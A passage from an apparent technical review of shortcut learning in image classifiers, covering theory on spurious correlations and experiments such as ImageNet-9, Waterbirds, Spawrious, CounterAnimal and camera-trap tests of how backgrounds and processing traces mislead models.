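If $r$ is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background lowers an image's score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct score of 1 into an error. As exceptions become more common, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper limit approaches zero.

A statistical skew can occur even with the four corner points, because training stops after a finite number of steps. At the first step, all images contribute equally to the gradient. If the background matches the label 95% of the time, the first update is proportional to 1 for the object weight and $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ for the background weight. Later steps correct this slowly, because by then the images have lost most of their effect on the gradient. The background's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the share that remains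 after 1,000 steps requires training to about a million steps.

To test this in neural networks, the researchers started with equal numbers of ordinary and exceptional images, then copied the ordinary ones until they outnumbered the exceptions by ten to one. Copying images does not change the geometry of the data, so any difference had to come from the statistics. Networks trained on the copied data relied more on the artificial cue, for both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

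### Model size and small groups

A large network can fit every training image by memorising some of them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argued that training favours solutions that memorise as few images as possible. The two-feature model shows how this can favour the background. With 3,000 training photographs, 10% of them with a reversed background, a rule based only on the object gets about 476 wrong, while a rule based only on the background gets about 355 wrong. The network therefore has fewer images to memorise if it relies on the background.

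The theorem uses a model of the same form with many added noise inputs, which let a linear classifier memorise individual images. If exceptions are rare enough and the background is a much cleaner signal than the object, a classifier with enough noise inputs misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group. Without the noise inputs, the error in that group can stay below a quarter.

The same pattern appeared in a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, in which few of the blond people are men. Widening a network improved its average accuracy but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 74.4% to below 40%. On Waterbirds, which shows birds pasted onto land and water, a small model reached 73.4% in its worst group, while models large enough to fit every training image reached 57.6% at best.

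These figures come from training that gave extra weight to images from small groups. Under ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the size of several kinds of network under ordinary training. Larger networks did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. Among networks that had already trained on other data, larger ones consistently did better on Waterbirds. The 2020 result is therefore a reason for caution when combining large models with reweighting, but not a general reason to choose a smaller network.

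The problem can also arise in small models. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input gave the label exactly. Another was ten times as large and matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right but scored below 40% on a test set where the large input usually matched the wrong label. Because that input was so large, a small weight on it was enough to classify most of the training examples correctly, and the classifier used the noise to fit the remaining 10%. Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to training's tendency to maximize the margin. They proved that a linear classifier forced to give all training examples the same margin would use only the exact input in this setting.

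### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pointed out that two networks trained in the same way often end up with different weaknesses, contrary to what the accounts so far suggest. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers that do equally well on an ordinary test set. Seemingly unimportant choices, such as the random starting weights, then determine which one a developer gets.

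One of their simple examples is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, early growth depends on the infection rate $\beta$ minus $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with five days. Early case counts can't distinguish the two, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 15% at the peak of the second.

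D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a common image classification network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the test images. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. In a separate experiment, ten networks for detecting eye disease differed more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on their standard test.

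Underspecification explains only part of the failure, however. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet but only 25.9% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings. The standard deviation on ObjectNet was just 0.2 points, so nearly all of the drop was common to every copy. The copies still made different mistakes. Two of them disagreed on about half the ObjectNet photographs, compared with about a quarter of the ImageNet photographs with the same labels. These tests show that equally accurate classifiers can differ, but they don't show which cues each one uses, because none of the tests isolates the background.

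### Is relying on context a mistake?

The two-feature model supports the view that the classifier has done nothing wrong. If wolves usually stand on snow, then snow is evidence of a wolf. The 1-to-4 rule is the best one for the data, so a developer who dislikes its 9.0% accuracy on reversed backgrounds has chosen the wrong data or the wrong goal. The original training data contains no sign that the background will match the label only half the time in use, but if it did, the 1-to-4 rule would average 53.9% accuracy and the object-only rule 84.1%.

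*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a class of regression models, that some reliance on a spurious feature can lower the error on test data from the same source as the training data. A cue can also be useful for prediction without being a cause. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of moonlight, which does not move the sea but is still a reasonable predictor of the tide.

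But the reply fails when the object determines the label. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the best rule for the training data does not use the shortcut, yet training still produced a classifier that depended on it. In Shah and colleagues' noisy experiment, even on test data like their training data, the networks scored 95% when 100% was possible. In both cases the training method was at fault, and a better statement of the goal would not have been enough to fix it.

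A classifier can reasonably use the background of a photograph when an animal is too distant or hidden to identify on its own. But when a wolf is in full view, the background adds little or no information, and a classifier that changes its answer when the snow is removed has made an error, even if wolves usually appeared with snow in the training set.

### From simplified models to large networks

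Proofs of this kind show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce reliance on a shortcut under stated conditions. They rule out some explanations, such as the idea that a network can rely on a shortcut over the object only if the shortcut is more reliable, or only if the network is oversized. They don't give the size of the effect in a particular large network, because the conditions are often extreme. For instance, Sagawa and colleagues' theorem applies when at least 99.95% of the training images fit the shortcut.

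Some predictions carry over to ordinary image networks. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on textures, such as fabrics and tissue samples, relied on a few coarse patterns even though many fine details predicted the label better. The study attributes this to simplicity bias and gradient starvation. Both fit the result, but other causes could also produce it.

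Other predictions depend on details that the simplest models leave out. In the crescent experiment, switching from plain gradient descent to Adam, a widely used variant, made no difference. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used a three-layer network and a different artificial task, and found that Adam led to much more use of the complex, reliable feature. The amount of data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data it fails to explain. On this view, more data can rule out a trivial shortcut because the list of its exceptions grows too long. More data can also make a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning, so a larger dataset isn't always safer.

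The hardest step is deciding what counts as a feature. In a toy model, the object and the background are separate inputs, but in a photograph they are mixed together in the same pixels. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies used partly artificial images because no general definition of a feature existed, and they give a rigorous definition only for networks with one hidden layer. Real datasets can also contain several shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of how available a cue is to a network and tests it on Waterbirds. Most of the birds in that dataset are landbirds, and this imbalance acted as a second shortcut. The measure identified the shortcut that the network learned quickly but missed the one it learned later.

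## Experiments that change the background and keep the object

With an image editor, a researcher can cut a wolf out of a snowy photograph, paste it onto grass and run the classifier on both versions. The wolf is the same in both, so any change in the classifier's answer comes from the edit.

Ordinary test photographs give weaker evidence than edited ones because the background isn't all that varies. Wolves photographed on grass may also be farther from the camera or have thinner summer coats, and either could be why a classifier does badly on them. Pasting the same wolf onto a new background removes these differences but introduces others, such as rough edges around the wolf and light that doesn't match the scene. The better experiments compare accuracy on two sets of edited pictures, one with backgrounds that suit the label and one with backgrounds that don't. Both sets have similar editing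 flaws, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background.

### How ImageNet-9 takes photographs apart

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs and kept the objects. They grouped 370 ImageNet labels into nine broad labels: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The test set, ImageNet-9, has 450 photographs for each broad label.

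Many ImageNet photographs come with a box marked around the object. The researchers used a program called GrabCut to trace the object's outline within the box. To make a background without the object, they repeated the largest strip of the picture outside the box until it filled the frame. They then pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs and manually removed test pictures with very bad cut-outs. They avoided AI tools that fill in missing regions, because such a tool might have learned that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect and put one there.

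In one version of the test set, each object appears on a background from another photograph with the same label. In a second version, the background comes from a photograph with a randomly chosen label. The background gap is accuracy on the first version minus accuracy on the second. It was 6 to 14 percentage points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on ImageNet's photographs of the nine broad labels.

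One design, a common convolutional network called ResNet-50, appears in both sets:

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background with the same label | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background with a random label | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, but one depends on the background more than twice as much as the other. An experiment without the same-label version would have missed this, because accuracy falls by similar amounts between the original photographs and random backgrounds, 19.9 points for the first network and 20.7 for the second. Most of the first network's loss already occurs when the object is placed on a new same-label background, so it must come largely from the editing.

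Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduces the gap. Training a network to distinguish 144 narrow labels instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs of the same labels made no noticeable difference.

### What the background can do alone

The researchers also trained networks on pictures with the object removed. These networks correctly labelled 40% to 50% of the original photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds in ImageNet therefore contain a good deal of information about the label. A small part of this information comes from the editing, because the size of the removed box indicates the size of the object. A network trained only on objects with black backgrounds scored about 23% on the pictures without objects, probably by using this clue.

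This experiment shows that a network can learn to use backgrounds, but not that networks with ordinary training do so. The background gap is better evidence for that, as is the accuracy of ordinary networks on pictures without objects. ResNet-50 trained on the nine labels classified 43.6% of these pictures correctly, even though every photograph in its training set contained an object. The version trained on all of ImageNet classified 17.8% correctly.

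Some backgrounds are much more misleading than others. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's label. An object is counted even if only one of many backgrounds fools the classifier, so this figure would tend to rise with the number of backgrounds tried. It is a measure of what someone could achieve by choosing the background on purpose. Most insect backgrounds fooled the classifier on few objects, but the most effective one made it predict "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects.

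Misleading backgrounds were rare in unedited photographs. Xiao and colleagues found that for about 3% of the test set, the classifier gave the background's label to the original photograph but recognised the object correctly against a random background.

They also report that a network trained on the original photographs needs the background to classify 35% of the test pictures correctly. It classifies these pictures correctly when they are unedited but incorrectly when the object is placed on a random background. The figure is probably too high, because it includes errors caused by the editing. The same network scored 86.0% on the original photographs, 73.8% with same-label backgrounds and 53.6% with random ones, so more than a third of the drop occurred even when the background suited the object.

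### Training on random backgrounds

If networks rely on backgrounds because backgrounds correlate with labels in the training set, a network trained without that correlation should not rely on them. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a network on objects with random backgrounds.

| Test pictures | Trained on original photographs | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.2% |
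| Same-label backgrounds | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Random backgrounds | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Backgrounds that always come from one particular wrong label | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The second network performed almost equally well whatever the background, and it learned almost nothing from backgrounds alone. This is strong evidence that networks rely on backgrounds because backgrounds correlate with objects in the training set.

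The network trained on random backgrounds lost 12.7 points on the original photographs. Most of that loss probably comes from training on cut-out objects, because a network trained on cut-outs with same-label backgrounds scored 75.0% on the same photographs, only 1.8 points higher than the network trained on random backgrounds.

### Better networks use backgrounds more and need them less

More accurate networks tended to do better on every edited version of ImageNet-9, including the pictures with only a background, but their background gaps tended to be smaller. Among the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate labelled 15.7% of the background-only pictures correctly and had a gap of 13.6 points, while the most accurate labelled 20.6% correctly and had a gap of 7.8 points.

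These results are compatible because a network can get better at using backgrounds and still become harder to mislead, as long as it improves more at using objects. Suppose a network adds up evidence for the right label and gets 0.4 units from the object and 0.5 from the background. It would be right from the background alone, but a background that pointed to a wrong label would outweigh the object. A network that gets 3 units from the object and 1 from the background would also be right from the background alone, but the object would outweigh a misleading background by 3 to 1.

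The trend is loose. Two of the five networks had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 77.2% and 77.6%, but gaps of 11.9 and 6.0 points. The network with the smaller gap was also better at labelling backgrounds alone. Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the gap directly. All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier.

### Waterbirds

ImageNet-9 measures reliance on correlations that already exist in web photographs, whereas Waterbirds has a correlation of known strength because the researchers created it. Sagawa and colleagues used a collection of photographs labeled with each bird's species and exact outline. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.

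In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on water and half on land, which gives enough pictures to measure accuracy in the groups that are rare in training. The researchers weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set so that the reported average would match the training conditions. A plain average over the test pictures would be lower.

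The worst-group accuracy of 60.0% reported earlier came from standard settings. Two other versions of ordinary training did far worse:

| Ordinary training of ResNet-50 | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 300 passes through the training set | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass through the training set | 93.8% | 6.7% |

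Average accuracy varies by less than four points, while worst-group accuracy varies by more than 50. With standard settings, the network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The penalty or the short training kept it from fitting all of these exceptions, and it mostly followed the background. A worst-group accuracy for "ordinary training" on Waterbirds is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings. Methods that use group labels during training can achieve much higher worst-group accuracy.

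Every Waterbirds image, in both the training and test sets, is a cut-out bird pasted onto a background. The same kind of rough edges therefore appear in both sets, so they can't explain why a network does worse on some groups. This is an advantage over ImageNet-9, where most of the networks were trained on unedited photographs. But Waterbirds isn't evidence of how common such strong correlations are in real collections, because its designers chose the 95% figure.

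### Spawrious

Image generators can change the background without cutting anything out. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to produce about 152,000 images of dogs. The descriptions combined four breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) with six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow), and varied the fur, pose and time of day. A second program wrote a caption for each image, and the researchers discarded images whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

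In the one-to-one versions of the dataset, the training set has two parts. Each breed appears against its own background in 97% of its pictures in one part and 87% in the other, and against a background common to all four breeds in the rest. In the hardest of these versions, labradors mostly stand in snow and dachshunds on mountains in training, but every dachshund in the test set stands in snow. In the many-to-many versions, one pair of breeds shares two backgrounds in training and the other pair shares two different ones. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test set.

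Ordinary training of ResNet-50 gave these accuracies on the changed backgrounds:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

Accuracy was 98% to 99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds, compared with 25% for guessing. The table gives averages over all four breeds, so accuracy in the worst group can't be higher than these figures and is probably lower.

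The errors also match the backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one version, the most common mistake was to label a dachshund "labrador", as one would expect from a network that associates snow with labradors. A shortage of dachshunds can't be the reason, because all four breeds have the same number of pictures.

The size of the drop is less informative. Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations of breeds and backgrounds partly by testing how badly an ordinary classifier did on them, so the hard versions are not typical. A caption with the word "dog" also doesn't guarantee that the image shows the right breed. If the generator draws dachshunds less accurately in snow, some of the errors come from the images rather than the classifier.

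### Vision-language models and misleading scenes

These experiments used networks that learned a fixed set of labels, whereas *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) measured how far 30 vision-language models rely on misleading cues when they answer questions such as "Is there a keyboard in the image?" Some of the models are recent, but all are open and small enough to run on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

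One edit reverses the ImageNet-9 design by keeping the scene and removing the object. A program erases every keyboard from a photograph of a desk, say, and fills in the gap, while the mouse and monitor stay. The right answer is now "no", but the scene suggests "yes". As a control, the researchers ask about an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, in the same edited picture. A model's reliance on the cue is then

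$$R = \Pr(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{cue misleads}) - \Pr(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{control}).$$

Subtracting the control corrects for models that output "yes" for almost anything. If a model wrongly outputs "yes" for 40% of the erased keyboards and 10% of the absent giraffes, its reliance on the scene is 0.3. Average reliance across the 30 models was 0.27, measured on 100 photographs.

Another edit pastes a word onto the picture. In the misleading version, the word names an object that is not in the picture, and the question is about that object. In the control, the word names an object that is in the picture.

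The researchers then checked whether reliance predicted errors on photographs they had not edited. For the pasted words, they used 1,162 photographs of objects with a real sticker or sign showing the wrong word. For the scenes, they used questions about objects that ordinary photographs suggest but don't contain, and a set of web images that other researchers had selected for misleading such models. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when ranking the models by reliance gives the same order as ranking them by errors, and 0 when there is no relationship.

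| Errors that reliance should predict | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false "yes" answers caused by real stickers | 30 | 0.76 |
| The same, for models not used to design the measure | 9 | 0.93 |
| False "yes" answers about objects an ordinary scene suggests | 18 | 0.78 |
| False "yes" answers on selected web images | 30 | 0.59 |
| The same, for models not used to design the measure | 9 | 0.80 |

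The sticker result is the most convincing because Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions before the models answered any test questions, and the correlation hardly changes when they allow for each model's general tendency to say "yes". However, they tested only nine models, six of which share the same basic design.

The result for ordinary scenes also holds after that adjustment, but it comes from the 18 models that the researchers used to develop the measure. For new models on the selected web images, the correlation of 0.80 between reliance and errors is weak evidence about scenes. The models' tendency to say "yes" predicted the errors even better, at 0.98, and after the researchers adjusted for it, the correlation with reliance fell to about zero.

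Reliance on one cue is a poor guide to reliance on another, so a developer would have to measure each cue separately. Models that depended heavily on the scene were not generally the ones that depended on text. Results differed even between two kinds of text. Models that were misled by a pasted sentence denying that a visible object was there tended to be less affected by real stickers, with a correlation of −0.50.

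When Mohammad and Younis swapped water and land behind the birds in Waterbirds, the accuracy of ten general-purpose vision-language models barely changed. The researchers had not trained these models on Waterbirds, so the models had not learned that dataset's 95% correlation between bird type and background. The test shows that this background no longer misleads such models much on this task, but it does not show that they ignore backgrounds in general.

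Changing the object can lower accuracy much more than changing the background. In *CounterCount*, Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026) showed 16 vision-language models pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears, and asked them to count. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered pictures were easy to read. The models tended to recognise a rabbit and answer "two" without making full use of the picture.

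### Traces that nobody can see

The same approach works for changes that no viewer would notice, such as the traces that cameras and software leave in the pixels. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 47 vision encoders detect these traces. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, which other programs can use to label the image or find similar ones.

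The researchers processed ImageNet photographs in known ways and trained a simple classifier to recover the processing from the encoder's output alone. With the best encoders, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression, the sharpening and the amount of resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression and 33% for the other two.

Camera makers were harder to identify, partly because the researchers hid the central 95% of each photograph so that the maker couldn't be inferred from the subject. With nine makers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was above 20% for every encoder trained to match images with text, and above 30% for some.

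To test whether these traces affect labels, Ramos and colleagues gave each test picture the most common label among the training pictures whose numbers were most similar to its own. In a favourable arrangement, only the training pictures with the test picture's correct label had the same compression as the test picture. In an unfavourable arrangement, only those with other labels did. The objects and backgrounds stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy came from the processing.

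In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić and colleagues applied this test to a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy differed between the two arrangements by 2.7 percentage points for compression and 4.2 for resizing. They also used 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene, one taken with a smartphone and one with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the task was to find the other in its pair. Success differed by 3.5 points depending on whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. These effects are small, considering that the researchers arranged the pictures to maximize them.

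Stojnić and colleagues also compared encoders trained on different datasets. A larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 labels, has a stronger link between JPEG settings and labels than the usual version, and encoders trained on it were more sensitive to the traces. Because the two versions also differ in other ways, the researchers ran a more controlled test with three equally large collections of captioned web photographs, selected so that the link between camera settings and topics was weak, natural or strong. The stronger the link, the more the camera traces interfered with the trained encoders' results.

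People can't find every spurious cue by looking at a classifier's mistakes. They may notice that many of the photographs show snow, but they can't see that a photograph has the wrong compression. An experiment can expose the compression trace only if a researcher thinks to test for it.

### How much of the effect comes from the editing

If encoders respond to compression and resizing, they may also respond to the processing used to paste an object onto a new background. The same-label version of ImageNet-9 partly controls for this because it is made with the same steps as the random version. But editing damage can also make the object harder to recognise and so increase the influence of the background. The background gap would then be larger for cut-outs than for intact objects, and subtracting one edited version's score from the other's would not correct for this.

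Mohammad and Younis checked their edits in two further ways. First, they erased patches of background about the size of an object. In the two models they tested, this changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Second, they ran an object detector on the 100 edited photographs, and it still found the erased object in 20 of them, perhaps from a shadow or an outline. A "yes" answer for one of these photographs may therefore be based on real evidence of the object. Excluding the 20 photographs lowered average reliance on the scene from 0.27 to 0.23 but hardly changed the order of the models.

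Generated pictures have no cut edges, but they may carry other traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on Stable Diffusion pictures, all saved with the same compression. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. The generator apparently reproduces both the traces in its training data and their correlation with particular subjects.

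Whether edited pictures resemble the ones a system will process depends on what the system is used for. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) points out that replacing a background now takes one click. Video-call software does it in real time, phone galleries include it, and other tools adjust the light on the subject to match the new scene. A classifier for pictures that people upload will therefore receive many with replaced backgrounds. A classifier for wildlife-camera photographs will not, so a wolf photographed on real grass is a better test of it than a wolf pasted onto repeated strips of grass from another picture.

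Random backgrounds also produce scenes that would never occur, such as a fish on a background from a photograph of a truck. The average loss of accuracy over random backgrounds does not predict the loss in any particular place. In the group formula from the first section, an editing experiment helps to estimate $a_g$, the accuracy within a group, but not $\pi_g$, how common the group will be in use.

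Mohammad and Younis tried to supply both parts. They predicted a model's error on a new collection as

$$\text{predicted error} = E_0 + R\,d,$$

where $E_0$ is its error on questions without a misleading cue and $d$ is the share of questions in the new collection on which the cue misleads. They estimated $d$ with a separate detection program. In a test on new, unedited photographs, the scene was misleading for 80% of the questions, and the researchers fixed their choice of model in advance. On two of the three collections, choosing the model with the lowest predicted error instead of the lowest $E_0$ reduced the actual error from 30.4% to 18.8%. On the third, a widely used collection called COCO, it made no real difference.

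The predictions were much less reliable as estimates of the error itself. On the new COCO photographs, the predicted error averaged 35.2%, but the models were wrong only 7.7% of the time. Nearly all the models answered most of COCO's supposedly misleading questions correctly. Measurements from edited pictures can therefore help choose between models, but they may greatly overstate how often a model will fail on real photographs.

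## Tests on photographs from new places

Editing experiments can show that a classifier relies on the background, but not how often this causes errors in practice. To measure that, researchers need unedited photographs from places not represented in the training set.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) begins with three photographs of cows, tagged by the commercial service Clarifai. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, also taken by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". People often repeat this example, but three hand-picked pictures can't show how common the error is. The rest of the study was designed to measure that.

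### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Biologists leave camera traps in the wild to take pictures whenever something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer frames the shots.

Beery and colleagues picked 20 camera locations at random from one region, with 57,868 images. Each image showed one of 15 kinds of animal, such as a coyote or a bobcat, or no animal. The researchers kept nine locations only for testing and a tenth for deciding when to stop training. At the other ten locations, they trained on images from even-numbered days and tested on images from odd-numbered days, which kept the seasons the same in both sets. They used a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet.

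| What the network received | Error at known locations | Error at new locations | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points | 2.2 |
| Only the animal, cropped out | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points | 2.4 |

These figures exclude the empty pictures. The overall mix of species was similar at the known and new locations, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

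For the second row, the researchers trained and tested a network using only the contents of boxes that people had drawn around the animals. The error at new locations was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones, so the wider scene was not the only cause. Some of the remaining difference may come from the strip of background inside each box. But a new camera also changes the light, the viewing angle, the distance to the animal and the type of flash. In one failure, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon".

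The fall from 22.0 to 11.4 points does not isolate the effect of the background, because cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input. The larger size may be why the error more than halved even at known locations, where the background was familiar.

Training on more pictures from the same locations improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. Accuracy on cropped animals was 80.6% with a quarter of each location's training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training locations to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap. The ability to find animals transferred to new locations better than the ability to identify them. A separate network that drew boxes around animals had an average precision of about 77% at known locations and 71% at new ones, and the difference nearly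 disappeared when the network could use several pictures from the same burst.

The researchers chose the locations at random and did not select the best pictures, so the 41% error rate estimates how often this network would fail at similar sites in the region. The estimate is rough, even with thousands of images, because they came from only nine new cameras and pictures from the same camera resemble each other. The researchers also can't tell from this design which change caused the errors, since the scenery, light and angle all change at once from one camera to the next.

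### Camera traps in 2026

Recognition in new regions is still poor. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tested CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match web images with their captions. It labels a picture by choosing the label whose text fits best. They added a small component to CLIP and trained it on camera-trap pictures from Africa. The resulting model correctly labeled 84.77% of African test pictures but only 16.17% of pictures from an American collection.

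They used images cropped to the animals, so most of the scenery was gone. The two collections also contain different species, so this test is harder than moving to another camera in the same region, and the drop of almost 69 points can't be compared directly with the 2018 results. Santamaria and colleagues report that their system, which adds a written description of each animal to the image, improved on the accuracy of models such as BioCLIP by 30% in tests of this kind.

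### Counting the errors that look like shortcuts

Another approach is to start from a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs and count those that a spurious correlate could explain. Peychev and colleagues wrote an error-sorting program that does this for ImageNet. To identify things that often appear together, they started with pairs of labels that other researchers had found in the same photographs. They removed pairs of similar things and pairs that had occurred together only once, which left 1,019 pairs. The program looks for wrong answers that form one of these pairs with something in the picture, such as "ski" for a photograph with a ski mask and mountains but no skis.

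By this rule, spurious correlations account for up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects, making them the second largest source of error that the program identified. Their share is much smaller for animals and plants. For man-made objects, their share grows as models become more accurate, because other errors are disappearing faster than these are.

The true share could be higher or lower than 15%. The expert panel of Vasudevan and colleagues attributed 52 errors by one large model to spurious correlations. The program attributed only seven of those 52 to spurious correlations, along with 24 other errors that the experts had explained differently. Some of the disagreement is by design, because the program always assigns the mildest explanation that fits.

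The rule does not cover some other errors. The program can detect a cue only if the cue is an ImageNet label, which snow and grass are not. It also does not count objects that a model misses because the usual cue is absent, such as the cow on the beach.

### CounterAnimal

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set of animal photographs grouped by background. The researchers took photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they then compared one CLIP model's accuracy across backgrounds. If accuracy varied by more than 5%, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the "hard" group. CounterAnimal has 7,174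 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Across all 45 animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. That drop is inflated, because the researchers used the model's own errors to choose the backgrounds. A fairer measure is the drop for the other CLIP models they tested, which was 9 to 24 percentage points.

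Networks trained only on ImageNet lost 8 to 20 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these networks are less vulnerable to these cues than CLIP. But the comparison favours the ImageNet networks, because nobody selected the photographs to expose those networks' weaknesses. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier tests on which CLIP looked unusually robust, because researchers had built those tests around the failures of ImageNet networks.

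The hard photographs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the background. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden by branches. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by using a program to trace each animal and replace everything else with grey. For a large CLIP model, the gap between the easy and hard groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. If the background had been the only cause, the gap should have shrunk to about zero.

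In a second test, the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because the model still received the whole picture, along with a mask showing where to look. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the background contributes to the gap but may not be the main cause. As with other cut-outs, imperfect tracing could have affected the results. With a less precise tracing program, the gap was 12.7 points instead of 8.5.

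*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal with a correlation of known strength between animal and background. It trains classifiers on pairs of similar animals, each shown against only one background, such as one bird always on snow and the other always on grass. It then tests the classifiers on the same kinds of animals against other backgrounds. This provides some of the control that Waterbirds does without pasting birds onto backgrounds, although a bird's pose may still change with its surroundings.

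A model's wrong answers sometimes reveal which cue it used. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) grouped images by background and recorded which labels CLIP gave most often. CLIP often labeled images with railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object had nothing to do with trains. This concentration of train labels is much better evidence that CLIP was using the tracks than errors alone would be, because pictures that were merely difficult would produce many kinds of mistakes.

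### Do better models solve the problem?

Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on the hard photographs. Among OpenAI's versions, the drop was 23.5 points for a small model and 15.1 for a larger one. For one medium-sized model, increasing the training data from about 400 million to two billion images only reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Stricter filtering of the training data helped more, reducing the drop to 14.4 points.

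*From What to How* (2025) also supports the view that larger models help. It found that scores from larger versions of CLIP better separate real examples of a label from pictures that contain only a misleading cue.

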